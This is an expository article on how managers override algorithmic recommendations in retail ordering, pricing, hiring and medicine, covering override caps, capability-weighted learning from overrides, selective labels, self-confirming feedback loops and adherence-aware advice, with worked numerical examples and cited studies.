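Overrides do not always do harm. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, giving a human banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower the advice's quality. The effect also depends on who does the overriding. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. But a person and a system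 together often do no better than the better of the two alone, according to a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*.

### Naive advice weighting

One reason for such disappointing results may be the way people combine their own view with the system's. Suppose the system forecasts that a store will sell 60 pots of yoghurt over the next three days. Going by memory, the manager would expect 50 in an ordinary week. She also knows that a street festival will add about 40, which the system has no record of. Her own estimate is therefore 90, and she settles halfway between the two figures:

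0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 75

Researchers call this habit naive advice weighting. People average their view with the system's instead of asking what they know that it does not. The manager's memory of ordinary sales is less accurate than the system's data, so she should keep its 60 and add only the festival:

60 + 40 = 100

Averaging leaves her 25 pots short in the festival week because she changes the forecast too little when she knows something useful. In a week without a festival, she has no good reason to change the forecast, but averaging in her guess of 50 still makes it worse by lowering it from 60 to 55.

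Averaging does make sense when two people or systems estimate the same thing and their errors are unrelated. Even then, the weights should depend on accuracy. If the system typically misses by 10 pots (measured as a standard deviation) and the manager by 20, an equal average misses by:

√(10² + 20²) ÷ 2 ≈ 11.2

This is worse than the system alone. The best weights here are 80 per cent for the system and 20 per cent for the manager, which bring the typical error down to about 8.9. These weights would still be no use for the festival. They would put the forecast at 66, because they discount the manager's extra 40 pots as noise in her guess, when those pots are a fact the system lacks.

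A manager who adjusts a forecast for private information may count that information twice. If head office has already entered the festival in the system's calendar, the forecast of 100 will include it, and a manager who adds another 40 will order far too much. She needs to see which events and data the system has used. The ordering screen could list them and ask for an adjustment with a reason ("+40, street festival") instead of a new total. This would make it harder to adjust a forecast out of habit, and the decision log would record exactly what information the manager contributed.

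### What a cap gains, and where to set it

A cap limits how many recommendations a manager may override in a given period or decision. Take one store manager at the invented retailer who makes 50 overrides a week, or 200 in four weeks. Of these, 60 each gain the store 40 euros compared with the recommendation, and 140 each lose it 25 euros:

60 × 40 − 140 × 25 = −1,100 euros

The store would have done better with no overrides at all. Now head office allows her only 50 in four weeks, and she uses them where she is surest. If 35 of the 50 are good and 15 bad, the result is:

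35 × 40 − 15 × 25 = 1,025 euros

The improvement depends on her choice. If she picked 50 of her 200 overrides at random, about 15 would be good and 35 bad, for a loss of 275 euros. A cap without selection shrinks the loss but cannot turn it into a gain. To break even, the share of good overrides has to reach:

25 ÷ (40 + 25) ≈ 38 per cent

That means at least 20 good overrides out of 50. The cap also makes her give up 25 good overrides worth 1,000 euros.

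To set a cap, the retailer could let managers override freely for a month and ask them to rank their changes by importance before the results come in. The table shows how the invented manager's 200 overrides might turn out, starting with those she ranked highest.

| Overrides, by her own ranking | Good | Bad | Result of this group (euros) | Running total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 35 | 15 | +1,025 | +1,025 |
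| 51–100 | 15 | 35 | −275 | +750 |
| 101–150 | 7 | 43 | −795 | −45 |
| 151–200 | 3 | 47 | −1,055 | −1,100 |

The running total is highest at 50, so a cap near 50 suits this manager. A cap of 100 would still leave a profit, which could mislead a head office that looked only at whether overrides made money on average. The retailer should repeat the exercise after a major update, because some of her good overrides will become unnecessary if the system learns to allow for road closures.

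The weak point of this method is the column of good and bad overrides, because if a manager cuts an order and the shelf empties, the store never finds out exactly how much the larger order would have sold. Random assignment avoids this problem, but 40 stores are too few to detect effects as small as those in the vending experiment. If sales growth typically varies between stores by 5 percentage points, a comparison of 20 stores with 20 others has a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than the 1.19 per cent that free overrides cost the vending company. With 184 workers on each side, roughly a third of the 553, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. The retailer could get a more precise comparison from its 40 stores by randomly assigning groups of products within each store, provided that similar products stay together. Otherwise, customers who find one yoghurt sold out will buy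 a similar one and distort the comparison.

### Blocking particular overrides instead

A cap lets managers choose which overrides to make. A company can also try to predict which ones will go wrong and block only those. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested this at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Software there sets a product's price separately for each country. Category managers can lower prices, but their discounts apply in every country where Zalando sells the product.

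The researchers ranked the managers' price changes by a score:

score = predicted margin at the manager's price − predicted margin at the software's price

For example, a jumper might cost Zalando 18 euros. If Zalando expects to sell 40 at the software's price of 30 euros, the margin is 480 euros. If it expects to sell 70 at the manager's price of 24 euros, the margin is 420 euros, so the score is −60.

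The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and only the lowest-scoring half of the price changes. For 15 days, Zalando blocked these changes on a random part of the assortment without telling the category managers. Prices there were 30 per cent higher and revenue 60 per cent lower, but profit rose by 237 per cent. The profit increase is probably so large because heavily discounted clothes earn little profit to begin with.

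In the second experiment, with around 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days, Zalando blocked every price change in the treated group, whatever its score. On products whose prices managers had wanted to change, revenue fell by 38 per cent and profit did not change significantly. Blocking reduced profit for the half with the better scores, so blocking everything stopped good overrides as well as bad ones.

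Three of the paper's four authors work for Zalando. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion, and jumpers that stay unsold at the higher price may need a deeper discount in spring. The score relies on the software's own forecast, so it is least reliable when the manager has information that the software lacks. If she has noticed a trend that will sell 90 jumpers at 24 euros, her price would earn 540 euros and beat the software's, but the score would still be −60.

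A company without such forecasts can use a simpler rule that stops managers from ordering less than the system proposes when a product has recently sold out. The rule requires only a record of when each shelf emptied. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* compared orders for perishable goods at a European supermarket chain. Managers ordered less than the system proposed in 14.6 per cent of cases when the product had not recently sold out, and in 20.7 per cent when it had. Like the manager in the yoghurt example, they seem to have mistaken sales for demand. In simulations, the rule led to fewer empty shelves and only slightly more stock. It would also block a manager whose refrigerator had broken down, so the retailer would need a way to allow such exceptions.

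### When a cap backfires

A cap works when most recommendations are sound and the system's errors are scattered, but it fails when the system gets many items wrong at once, such as after a faulty data feed or at the start of a transport strike. Suppose a feed error spoils 150 of the store's 250 orders in one week and each bad order costs 25 euros. A manager with all 50 overrides left can correct 50 orders, but the other 100 cost the store 2,500 euros, more than the 2,125 euros that the cap gained over unlimited overrides in four weeks. If she has already used all her overrides, the loss is 3,750 euros.

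The retailer can guard against this by suspending the cap when many managers reach it on the same day, or when the day's recommendations differ sharply from usual. Managers also need a way to report a general fault without using up overrides. If they can object only by changing orders one by one, a manager who has reached her limit cannot warn anyone.

Limiting the number of overrides also treats small and large errors alike. A manager who has used up her overrides on yoghurt should still be able to stop an order for 450 pots that should be for 45. Head office could exempt orders above a certain value, or any change that a second person confirms.

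The period an allowance covers also matters. If it is monthly, cautious managers may save overrides for emergencies, then use up the rest in the last week, when they have nothing useful to change. The vending company's limit applied to each machine, so a worker could not save overrides from one machine for another. Such a limit works badly when one store has a festival outside and may need twenty changes while the rest need none.

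A cap also changes how to interpret the decision log, because adherence will rise as soon as the limit takes effect, even if managers disagree with the system as much as before. The retailer can still track disagreement by letting managers record an objection without changing the order. If a manager used both of her permitted changes on the two worst recommendations and recorded an objection to the third, it would be unfair to blame her for losses from the third.

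## Learning from accepted and overridden recommendations

A retailer that keeps a decision log can use it to retrain the ordering system. The simplest way is to treat the quantity the manager finally ordered as the right answer for each decision (a "label" in machine learning) and adjust the system until it would have recommended the same quantity.

The juice order from store 17 shows why an override makes a poor label. The manager's order of 30 bottles was better than the recommended 48, but only because of the road closure. An order of 23 would have met demand exactly. In an ordinary week, an order of 30 would leave the store 8 bottles short. The system can safely infer only that this manager, with the knowledge available that week, preferred 30 to 48.

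Medicine has the longest record of overridden recommendations. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts, depending on the study. Most of that research treats overrides as failures and looks for ways to reduce them. Singh and colleagues propose that systems learn from overrides instead, provided that the system first classifies each one by type.

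### Five types of override

Their framework sorts overrides by the source of the disagreement, and each type calls for a different change. They wrote it for clinics that treat chronic illness. The table lists their types with examples from management.

| Type | A managerial case | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A store manager knows that a street festival will double Saturday's trade | The system's inputs, for instance by adding a calendar of local events |
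| Judgement | A manager sees the same figures as the system but thinks a reserve of 15 pots too large for yoghurt that expires in days | The value the system places on waste and on empty shelves |
| Workflow | A manager agrees with an order but has nobody to unload it on Friday | Nothing, and the case stays out of the training data |
| Protocol | A manager rejects a promotion because company rules require two years in the post | The system's record of the rules |
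| Capability | A new manager has never run a second bake of bread and rejects the order for extra dough | The estimate of this manager's skill at the task, and the help on offer |

Only a judgement override is a direct assessment of the recommendation's quality. If the retailer mistook the festival override for a judgement override, the system would start ordering too much every Saturday.

The workflow type is the hardest to apply to shops. A single postponed delivery is noise and can be left out without harm. But a manager who moves the same delivery every Friday is reacting to a handling cost that the ordering formula omits. This pattern belongs in the context category, and a retailer that filtered it out would never learn about the cost.

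Singh and colleagues suggest inferring the type of an override from four clues: how far the chosen alternative departs from the recommendation, the person's past overrides, what skilled colleagues do in the same situation, and any stated reason. A manager who rejects every second bake but few other recommendations probably lacks practice with baking. The clues often conflict, so the classifier assigns a probability to each type instead of choosing one.

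### Weighting a response by capability

The next step is to estimate how good each action is from the choices people make. Singh and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into scores, which developers also use to train language models on human preferences. Let r be the recommendation, a′ the manager's alternative, and R the value of an action in a given situation and under given incentives. Then:

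P(manager prefers a′ to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)])

σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If both actions have the same value, the probability is 50 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent as the alternative becomes better. The new part is β(κ), which depends on κ, the person's estimated capability for this kind of task on a scale from 0 to 1:

β(κ) = β0 + β1κ

With β0 = 0.1 and β1 = 0.9, an expert with κ = 0.9 has β = 0.91, and a novice with κ = 0.1 has β = 0.19. If the alternative is better by two units on the model's scale, the expert will choose it 86 per cent of the time and the novice 59 per cent, which is not much better than chance. The training procedure therefore weights each response by β(κ), so that an expert's choice changes the estimated values more than a novice's.

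The purpose of the weights is to prevent suppression bias, in which a system stops making correct recommendations because people who could not judge or carry them out overrode them. Suppose the retailer's system recommends extra dough for a second bake at three o'clock. This would raise sales, but the manager has to rearrange shifts to do it. Of ten managers, seven novices override the recommendation and three experts accept it. A simple count gives 30 per cent acceptance, and the system would learn to drop the advice. The weighted count is:

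- against: 7 × 0.19 = 1.33
- in favour: 3 × 0.91 = 2.73
- weighted share of acceptance: 2.73 ÷ (1.33 + 2.73) ≈ 67 per cent

The full method fits values to all the responses instead of counting votes, but the weights shift its result in the same direction. The novices' overrides are still useful as a sign that they need help with the second bake. In an illustration by Singh and colleagues, 15 per cent of experienced doctors override a recommendation to start a heart drug, compared with 80 per cent of early-career nurse practitioners. A gap this wide suggests that the recommendation is sound and that many staff need support to follow it.

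A company that can't build the full model can still weight responses by a rough proxy such as experience. Singh and colleagues advise it to also check whether the recommendations drift towards simpler actions, which would be a symptom of suppression.

### How far to trust the weights

The result for the ten managers depends heavily on the capability scores. If the novices score 0.3 and the experts 0.7, their weights are 0.37 and 0.73, and the weighted share of acceptance falls to 46 per cent. The experts lose the vote, although the managers' ranking is unchanged.

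Those scores come partly from the data they are meant to correct. Singh and colleagues rate each person's capability by how well the current estimate of the values predicts that person's responses, then use those ratings to re-estimate the values, and repeat. Suppose the retailer begins by treating all ten managers alike. The majority rejects the second bake, so the first estimate is that the advice is bad, which matches the novices' responses but not the experts'. If the scores then swap, to 0.9 for the novices and 0.1 for the experts, the weighted share of acceptance is 8 per cent instead of 67. Both figures are consistent with the same ten responses, and which one the procedure reaches depends on its starting point.

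Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and offer two safeguards. First, they base initial capability scores on credentials, experience and specialist training. Second, they test the trained model against the outcomes of cases it wasn't trained on. If the actions it prefers led to worse results, they discard it and start again with firmer assumptions about capability. The retailer could run this test on the second bake within days, because sales and waste figures come in quickly, but testing promotions might take years.

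Experts can also share the same error. Many of Zara's managers used the same rule of thumb for clearing stock, so weighting their price changes by experience would have taught the software to mark down more. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias, and warn that a model can converge on a shared error faster with their weights than without them. Weighting can also spread prejudice through the system's advice to everyone, for example if a recruiter with a high weight tends to reject applicants from one group. Their framework does not yet include a fairness constraint, which they consider necessary before large-scale use.

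The method also needs managers who differ in skill. If all ten were equally capable, their responses could not be used to tell a bad recommendation from a difficult one. Singh and colleagues drew on a single deployment for the framework and had not reported any validation of its predictions when they published it in April 2026. The case for distinguishing types of override is convincing without that validation, but the formula still needs testing, and a retailer should compare it with equal weights before relying on it.

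### Missing outcomes

Checking advice against results is only possible where someone observes the results. Often nobody does, because the result depends on the action taken. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), as its discussion of lending and hiring explains, a lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer observes job performance only if it hires the candidate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) puts it formally:

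Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0

Y* is the true result, D is the decision, and Y is the recorded result. The decision depends on recorded features X and possibly on unrecorded features U. The gap between Y and Y* is less of a problem in stock ordering than in hiring, because sales equal demand unless the item sells out.

A common remedy is inverse-propensity estimation, which uses past decisions to estimate how a new policy would have performed. It looks at the cases where the past decision happens to match the new policy's choice and weights each one by how rare that match was:

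estimated value = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (mᵢ × yᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases, mᵢ is 1 if the past action matches the new policy's action and 0 otherwise, yᵢ is the result, and pᵢ is the probability of the past action given the recorded information.

Suppose a new screening program would have interviewed 100 of last year's applicants, 60 with conventional careers and 40 career changers. The recruiters interviewed half of the first group, or 30 people, and the firm hired 3 of them. They interviewed a tenth of the second group, or 4 people, and the firm hired 2. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 66. The estimate is:

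(3 ÷ 0.5 + 2 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 100 = 26 per cent

Each hired career changer counts ten times, to represent themselves and nine similar people whom nobody interviewed. This makes the estimate fragile. If the firm had hired one of the four career changers instead of two, the estimate would be 16 per cent. If recruiters had never interviewed a career changer, the formula would have no data on career changers to weight.

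The more serious weakness is that the record can lack information that people acted on. Suppose the recruiters interviewed those four because colleagues had personally recommended them, but the file does not mention this. The other 36 career changers had no such recommendation, and the firm would have hired perhaps 5 per cent of them. The program's true yield is then about 10 per cent, and the estimate of 26 per cent is more than twice as high. The same error can occur with orders. If managers place large orders mainly before festivals that the system does not know about, the log will make large orders look profitable in any week.

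Without an assumption about unrecorded information, the data usually support only a range of estimates. In the example, the firm hired 5 of the 100 applicants and the outcomes of 66 are unknown, so the yield could be anywhere from 5 to 71 per cent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches single estimates only by assuming that nothing unrecorded affects both the decision and the result, and that every kind of case had some chance of either decision.

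Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, examined whether the first assumption was plausible by studying a Fortune 500 company's decisions to interview applicants for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. They used inverse-propensity weighting to estimate that the company would eventually hire 32 per cent of the applicants chosen by a conventional prediction algorithm, compared with 10 per cent of those chosen by human screeners. The screeners saw largely the same résumés as the algorithm and did not meet the applicants, so they had little private information to act on.

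Li and colleagues could also check this, because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random and some screeners were stricter than others. If screeners could usefully judge quality beyond the résumé, the few applicants who passed a strict screener should have done better than the many who passed a lenient one, but they did not. A retailer could not assume that its store managers also have nothing useful to add, because they see the street, the stockroom and the customers. The evidence from the hiring study is also limited, because the outcome is whether the company hired someone, which depends on its own interviewers. Job ratings and promotions supported the same conclusion but were available for only a small group.

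Another approach fills in missing outcomes with expert opinion, treating cases on which experts reliably agree as if their outcomes were known. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines the opportunities and risks of learning from such agreement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested the method in simulations that varied how far experts shared a bias. The method did best in every simulation with missing outcomes except the one that represented its known failure mode. As with capability weights, the practical difficulty for a manager's decisions is that agreement among experts cannot expose a mistake they all make.

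### Errors that confirm themselves

Results can mislead even when someone records every one of them, because the advice may have produced them. Return to the yoghurt, for which customers want 20 pots a day, and suppose that the forecast has slipped to 15. Under the original rule, the store still aims for 60 pots, because the reserve of 15 comes on top of three days' forecast sales. It sells all 60, an average of 20 a day, and the forecast starts to recover. Now suppose the retailer abolishes the reserve to reduce waste. The store aims for 45 pots, sells 45 and records 15 a day:

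new forecast = 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 = 15

The error is now permanent because the store no longer has the reserve of yoghurt, which had also provided evidence of demand. The usual accuracy report does not show the error, because the system forecast 15 and the store sold 15.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a feedback loop in intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, clinicians move the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record then counts the prediction as correct, and the next update reinforces the error. The paper simulates such loops with hospital, income and credit risk data, assuming the worst case, in which every false alarm changes the recorded outcome. Retrained models got worse, while their measured performance could look stable or even improve. Frequent updates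 did more damage when each one discarded older data.

Managers can usually correct some errors, so the loop should be weaker in practice. It also occurs outside hospitals. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of the American property website Zillow, whose price estimates amplified errors in house prices. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) gives a similar example of a model that learns from purchases made at prices it recommended.

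If a retailer counts every recommended order that managers accept as a correct label, most of its new training data will consist of the system's own output. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models this process as a dataset that gains some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the current model in each round. Suppose the retailer starts with 10,000 orders that managers placed by themselves and adds 10,000 a week, of which managers accept 8,000 unchanged. After ten weeks, 80,000 of the 110,000 examples, or 73 per cent, repeat what the system recommended. Some of these acceptances followed a careful check and are good evidence that the recommendation was right, but the others only feed the system's output back into its training. In the paper's experiments with image and other classifiers, retraining on later data improved accuracy but increased bias, so rising accuracy is weak evidence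 that bias is not growing.

Acting on a correct recommendation can also make later ones less accurate. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse scores that already prompt people to intervene. Suppose a system correctly warns that an employee is about to resign, and she stays because her manager gives her a raise. If the system learns only that she stayed, it will rate similar employees as low risk next year, their managers will do nothing, and they will leave. The log has to include the raise, or the update will treat the correct warning as an error.

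The hardest error to find is a recommendation that the system has wrongly stopped making. If it stops recommending the second bake, no store will try it on the system's advice, so no new result can show that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues give the example of clinics whose staff habitually refer too few patients to heart specialists. The system learns to suggest fewer referrals, and the patients who needed one appear in the data as ordinary cases of worsening illness. All the routine indicators look normal because staff rarely override the system and the model's estimates are stable.

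### Keeping some evidence independent

To break these loops, the retailer needs some data that the system's current estimates did not shape. The least expensive way to get it is to vary recommendations at random where mistakes cost little. For a small share of yoghurt orders, the system could recommend a few pots more or fewer than its best estimate and log the probability of each choice. This also solves part of the problem of private information. Managers may still change orders for unrecorded reasons, but they do not influence the random choice of recommendation. The retailer can therefore estimate the effect of recommending more by comparing weeks according to what the system recommended, regardless of what the manager ordered.

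Random variation is harder to defend when the decision affects someone's career. An employer might still draw lots between applicants with almost equal scores, since it has no good reason to prefer either. The system could also favour cases where its predictions are uncertain. Li and colleagues tested an algorithm that ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, it ranks the one with the less certain prediction higher, because interviewing that person would provide more information.

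In their estimates, a system that never explores selects fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interview. These applicants made up 9.4 per cent of those the company interviewed. The share would have fallen to 4.2 per cent under the conventional algorithm, which updates its data but chooses only the applicants with the best current predictions, and risen to 24.3 per cent under the exploring algorithm. Its estimated hiring rate was 27 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the conventional algorithm and 10 per cent for the screeners. These figures come from simulations on past applications, in which the algorithms could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed.

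A retailer should also have managers decide some cases without seeing a recommendation. The standard practice of testing a new version on data left out of its training is not enough if the old version influenced the results in that data. In the yoghurt example without a reserve, a test on last month's sales would confirm the forecast of 15. The retailer could instead let managers order a random set of products unaided, stock those shelves generously, and test the new version against the resulting sales. Shadow mode, in which the system's recommendations are recorded but not acted on, cannot reveal these loops in advance because, as Adam and colleagues point out, predictions that nobody sees cannot affect the outcomes.

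Where advice-free cases are impractical, the system can ask for a judgement before it shows the recommendation. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions both before and immediately after a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. At the retailer, five such cases a week for each manager would produce 200. If a manager plans to order 50 pots, sees a recommendation of 60 and then orders 56, the advice moved her order 6 of the 10 pots towards the recommendation. If she had already planned to order 60, her acceptance is independent support for the recommendation, and the retailer can give such acceptances more weight in training.

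Advice that the system has withdrawn needs its own share of the weekly recommendations. If the retailer reserves 2 per cent for it, managers will see 200 such recommendations a week, or five each. With 20 kinds of withdrawn advice, each kind will appear 130 times in a quarter, enough to estimate its acceptance rate to within about 9 percentage points either way. A few of the accepted recommendations will also produce sales and waste figures. The system should choose the cases at random, but show difficult advice more often to managers able to carry it out, and record the probabilities so that an analyst can correct for the imbalance. Advice that the retailer withdrew for legal or safety reasons should stay withdrawn.

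Removing suspect data is a partial substitute for collecting better data. Adam and colleagues found that automatic methods for spotting corrupted labels did no better than chance on the credit data. A cruder rule, which left out every case the model had flagged as high risk, worked best on the hospital data. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, likewise concludes that removing possibly confounded outcomes may limit contamination when hospitals retrain a model already in clinical use. But a model retrained this way learns least about the cases on which people act.

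### Companies that retrain on staff responses

Several companies published results in 2025 and 2026 from retraining systems on staff feedback. Most of these systems draft text or answer questions, and there is less evidence on whether such feedback improves management decisions.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot at Airbnb in which forty customer support employees used software that retrieved documents and drafted replies. In more than 5,000 cases, the employees recorded which of two drafts they preferred, whether they used it and why, which documents were relevant and what information was missing. The share of relevant documents among the top eight rose from 35.7 to 41.0 per cent, and staff adopted 4.5 per cent more of the drafts. Airbnb also cut the time between updates from months to weeks.

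Ordinary training data would have produced much of the improvement. A model trained on labels that Airbnb collected separately from live work reached 39.4 per cent on the same measure, so the live feedback added 1.6 points. The test cases came from the live process, which may have favoured the model trained on feedback from that process.

The pilot suggests that what people do with a recommendation is a valuable check on what they say about it. Before training, the team removed examples that failed a check by a language model, including ones where an employee's feedback conflicted with the reply sent. This removed 14.3 per cent of the examples for document retrieval and 34.5 per cent of those for drafting. Training on strongly preferred drafts raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but made citations less accurate. When the team kept only drafts that staff had both preferred and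 used, citations were more accurate than the original model's, and helpfulness still rose to 0.718.

Staff reported missing information more reliably during a case than afterwards. Reviewers agreed with 76.5 per cent of the reports made during a case and 63.9 per cent of those made later. Ratings of drafts and documents were about as reliable when staff made them afterwards. A store manager might therefore note the festival when changing the order and leave other comments until later.

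A second Airbnb system shows how little training on edits can add. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that writes case notes for staff to correct. The team trained the model only on edits that clearly improved a note, because some edits reflected personal taste. In a test on 1,200 conversations, this raised the overall quality score from 0.879 to 0.885. The difference was statistically significant, but few users would notice it. Handling time fell by 3 per cent at the pilot sites, but that saving came from the whole change from summaries written at the end of a case to notes written during it.

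Simple ratings provide even less information. NVIDIA collected 1,224 ratings of an internal assistant, 495 of them negative, according to *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025). The team traced 26 of the negative ratings to questions sent to the wrong specialist module and estimated by extrapolation that about 16 came from badly rephrased questions. The remaining 91.5 per cent were classed as "other". A retailer that recorded only thumbs down on its orders would likewise not know what caused the complaints.

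The closest case to a managerial decision comes from the Chinese logistics company SF Express, where auditors decide disputes over liability for damaged parcels. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, turned the auditors' decisions into written rules and refined them over 22 days. They classified each disagreement between the rules and the auditors as a missing rule, a wrong rule or a conflict between rules, grouped disagreements with the same cause, and proposed a correction. A regression gate then rejected any correction that broke cases the rules had got right. Because the rules are readable, a person can inspect a change before approving it, which is harder with an updated neural network.

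In one early round, the audit screen displayed the current liability code, which an auditor might have changed minutes earlier as part of the decision. The system treated the changed code as the original, and accuracy fell from 90 to 70 per cent. The team fixed the rule, but logging the inputs before each decision would have prevented the error.

The rules were 79.6 per cent accurate on the main set of 993 cases, which the team also used to develop them, compared with 72.7 per cent for the language model they replaced. Approving every case would have been 74.6 per cent accurate. On 1,462 cases kept out of development, the rules scored 77.3 per cent, and approving everything would have scored 76.6 per cent. The rules have not shown a clear advantage in accuracy over blanket approval on new cases, but they are still more useful because blanket approval would catch no unjustified claims.

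"Accuracy" here also means agreement with the auditors. Zha and colleagues describe the auditors' continuing review of every case as ground truth at no extra cost. But the system gives the auditors a reference answer, and if they see it before deciding, some of their agreement will result from the system's influence. The regression gate rejects changes that contradict past agreement, so it would also protect errors the auditors accepted because of that influence. Recording an auditor's verdict before showing the reference answer, even in a few cases a day, would show how much of the agreement is independent.

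## Recommendations designed for managers who do not always follow them

An adherence-aware recommender system uses what it has learned about how managers respond to advice. It predicts what a manager will do with each possible recommendation and chooses whichever is predicted to lead to the best result. The recommendation may differ from the action the system would take if it could act alone.

### When the best plan is not the best advice

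Suppose the retailer's system considers a two-step plan for barbecue meat. On Monday the store manager would order a large batch at a discount, and on Thursday she would cut the price to clear it before it expires. The plan earns 100 euros if she cuts the price and nothing if she doesn't, because the surplus spoils. The usual order earns 60 euros. If she carries out each recommendation with probability θ (the Greek letter theta), the large order earns an average of 100θ once she has placed it. It beats the usual order only if:

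100θ > 60, or θ > 0.6

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, set out the general model. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The manager has a usual policy, the system recommends another, and what happens is a mixture of the two:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

This mixture can do worse than either policy alone. In the example, the manager may also ignore Monday's advice, place her usual order and earn 60 euros. Recommending the two-step plan therefore earns, on average:

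θ × 100θ + (1 − θ) × 60

| Adherence θ | Two-step plan recommended (euros) | Usual order recommended (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 |

When a system recommends placing a large order and later cutting the price, a manager who follows three recommendations in ten does worse than one who ignores them all, because she sometimes places the order and then usually fails to cut the price. At Zara's initial adherence rates, such a plan would have narrowly paid off in countries where Zara owned its stores (61 per cent adherence) and lost money in franchise countries (46 per cent).

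Even rare deviations can make a plan worse than the manager's usual practice if they are expensive enough. If missing the price cut cost the store 1,000 euros, a manager with 95 per cent adherence who had placed the large order would earn an average of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 euros, less than the usual order brings in. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence below 100 per cent, there are problems in which the plan that is best under full adherence does worse than the manager's usual practice, by an arbitrarily large margin. Their proof uses a plan that leads into an unfamiliar situation where the manager's habits cause a lasting loss. This is a worst-case result, with a problem constructed to fit each level of adherence. For any one problem, the plan that is best under full adherence is still the best advice if adherence is close enough to 100 per cent.

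Their simulation of machine maintenance gives a better idea of ordinary losses. The machine passes through eight conditions as it wears out, and in the last it is broken. If the operator always follows the recommendations, the best plan is to wait through the first four conditions and then repair. If the operator never repairs when ignoring the recommendations, this plan remains the best advice as long as adherence is at least 88 per cent. Below that, a plan that assumes full adherence loses up to 13.34 per cent of the achievable return. If the operator's own habit is to repair the machine once it breaks, the loss is never more than 4.01 per cent. A system therefore needs data on what managers do when they override it, as well as how often they override it.

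An adapted system might, for example, recommend a repair one period before it becomes urgent. If the operator follows half of such recommendations, having two chances to recommend the repair raises the probability that it is done on time from 50 to 75 per cent.

Many decisions need no such adjustment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when each decision brings its own result and does not affect the next, θ changes the expected result but not the best advice, provided the manager either follows a recommendation exactly or falls back on habit. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a broader model, in which a person may respond with any available action and the probabilities depend on the advice and the situation. Adjusting the advice can then matter even for a single order. If the yoghurt manager averages her own figure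 of 50 pots with the system's 60, she orders only 55. The system would have to recommend 70 to get her to order 60.

### Estimating adherence

The system usually has to estimate θ from past responses. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, build this estimate into Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns the long-run value of each action through trial and error. After n responses, the next one updates the estimate:

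new θ = (n × old θ + y) ÷ (n + 1)

Here y is 1 if the manager followed the recommendation and 0 if not. If she followed 40 of 50 recommendations, θ is 0.8, and one more override lowers it to about 0.78. The program calculates the value of an action as if the manager will follow the next recommendation with probability θ and otherwise do what she usually does. Faros and colleagues prove that the learned values become correct over time if θ is constant, the manager's usual policy always gives the same action in the same situation, and that policy is available to the program.

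Managers are unlikely to follow recommendations at a constant rate. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) model patients' adherence to daily treatment advice as depending on both past recommendations and past adherence. A manager's trust may also change after a run of good or bad advice, although the model was not designed for managers.

A manager may also appear to follow advice when she is only doing what she always does. Suppose 30 of the 50 recommendations matched what she would have ordered anyway, and she followed 10 of the other 20. Her recorded adherence is 80 per cent, but she followed only 50 per cent of the recommendations that differed from her own plans. The two-step plan looks profitable at 80 per cent adherence but loses money at 50 per cent. The retailer can distinguish followed advice from coincidental agreement by asking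 for her intended order before showing her the recommendation, as in the test of independent judgement described earlier.

If the manager's adherence rate, θ, is uncertain, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend planning for its lowest plausible value. This protects against ruinous plans, but it can also keep the system from learning θ. When θ is very low, the best advice in their model is to do what the manager already does. A system that gives only this advice cannot learn whether she would follow anything else. It will record 100 per cent adherence without changing any of her decisions.

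Adherence also counts a small change the same as a large one. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) measured the size of the change instead. In five districts of Sierra Leone, managers could override a system that allocated medicines to health facilities. The average difference between the recommended and actual quantities, on a normalised scale, ranged from 0 in one district to 0.109 in another. Tailoring recommendations to managers who stay this close to them would probably gain little.

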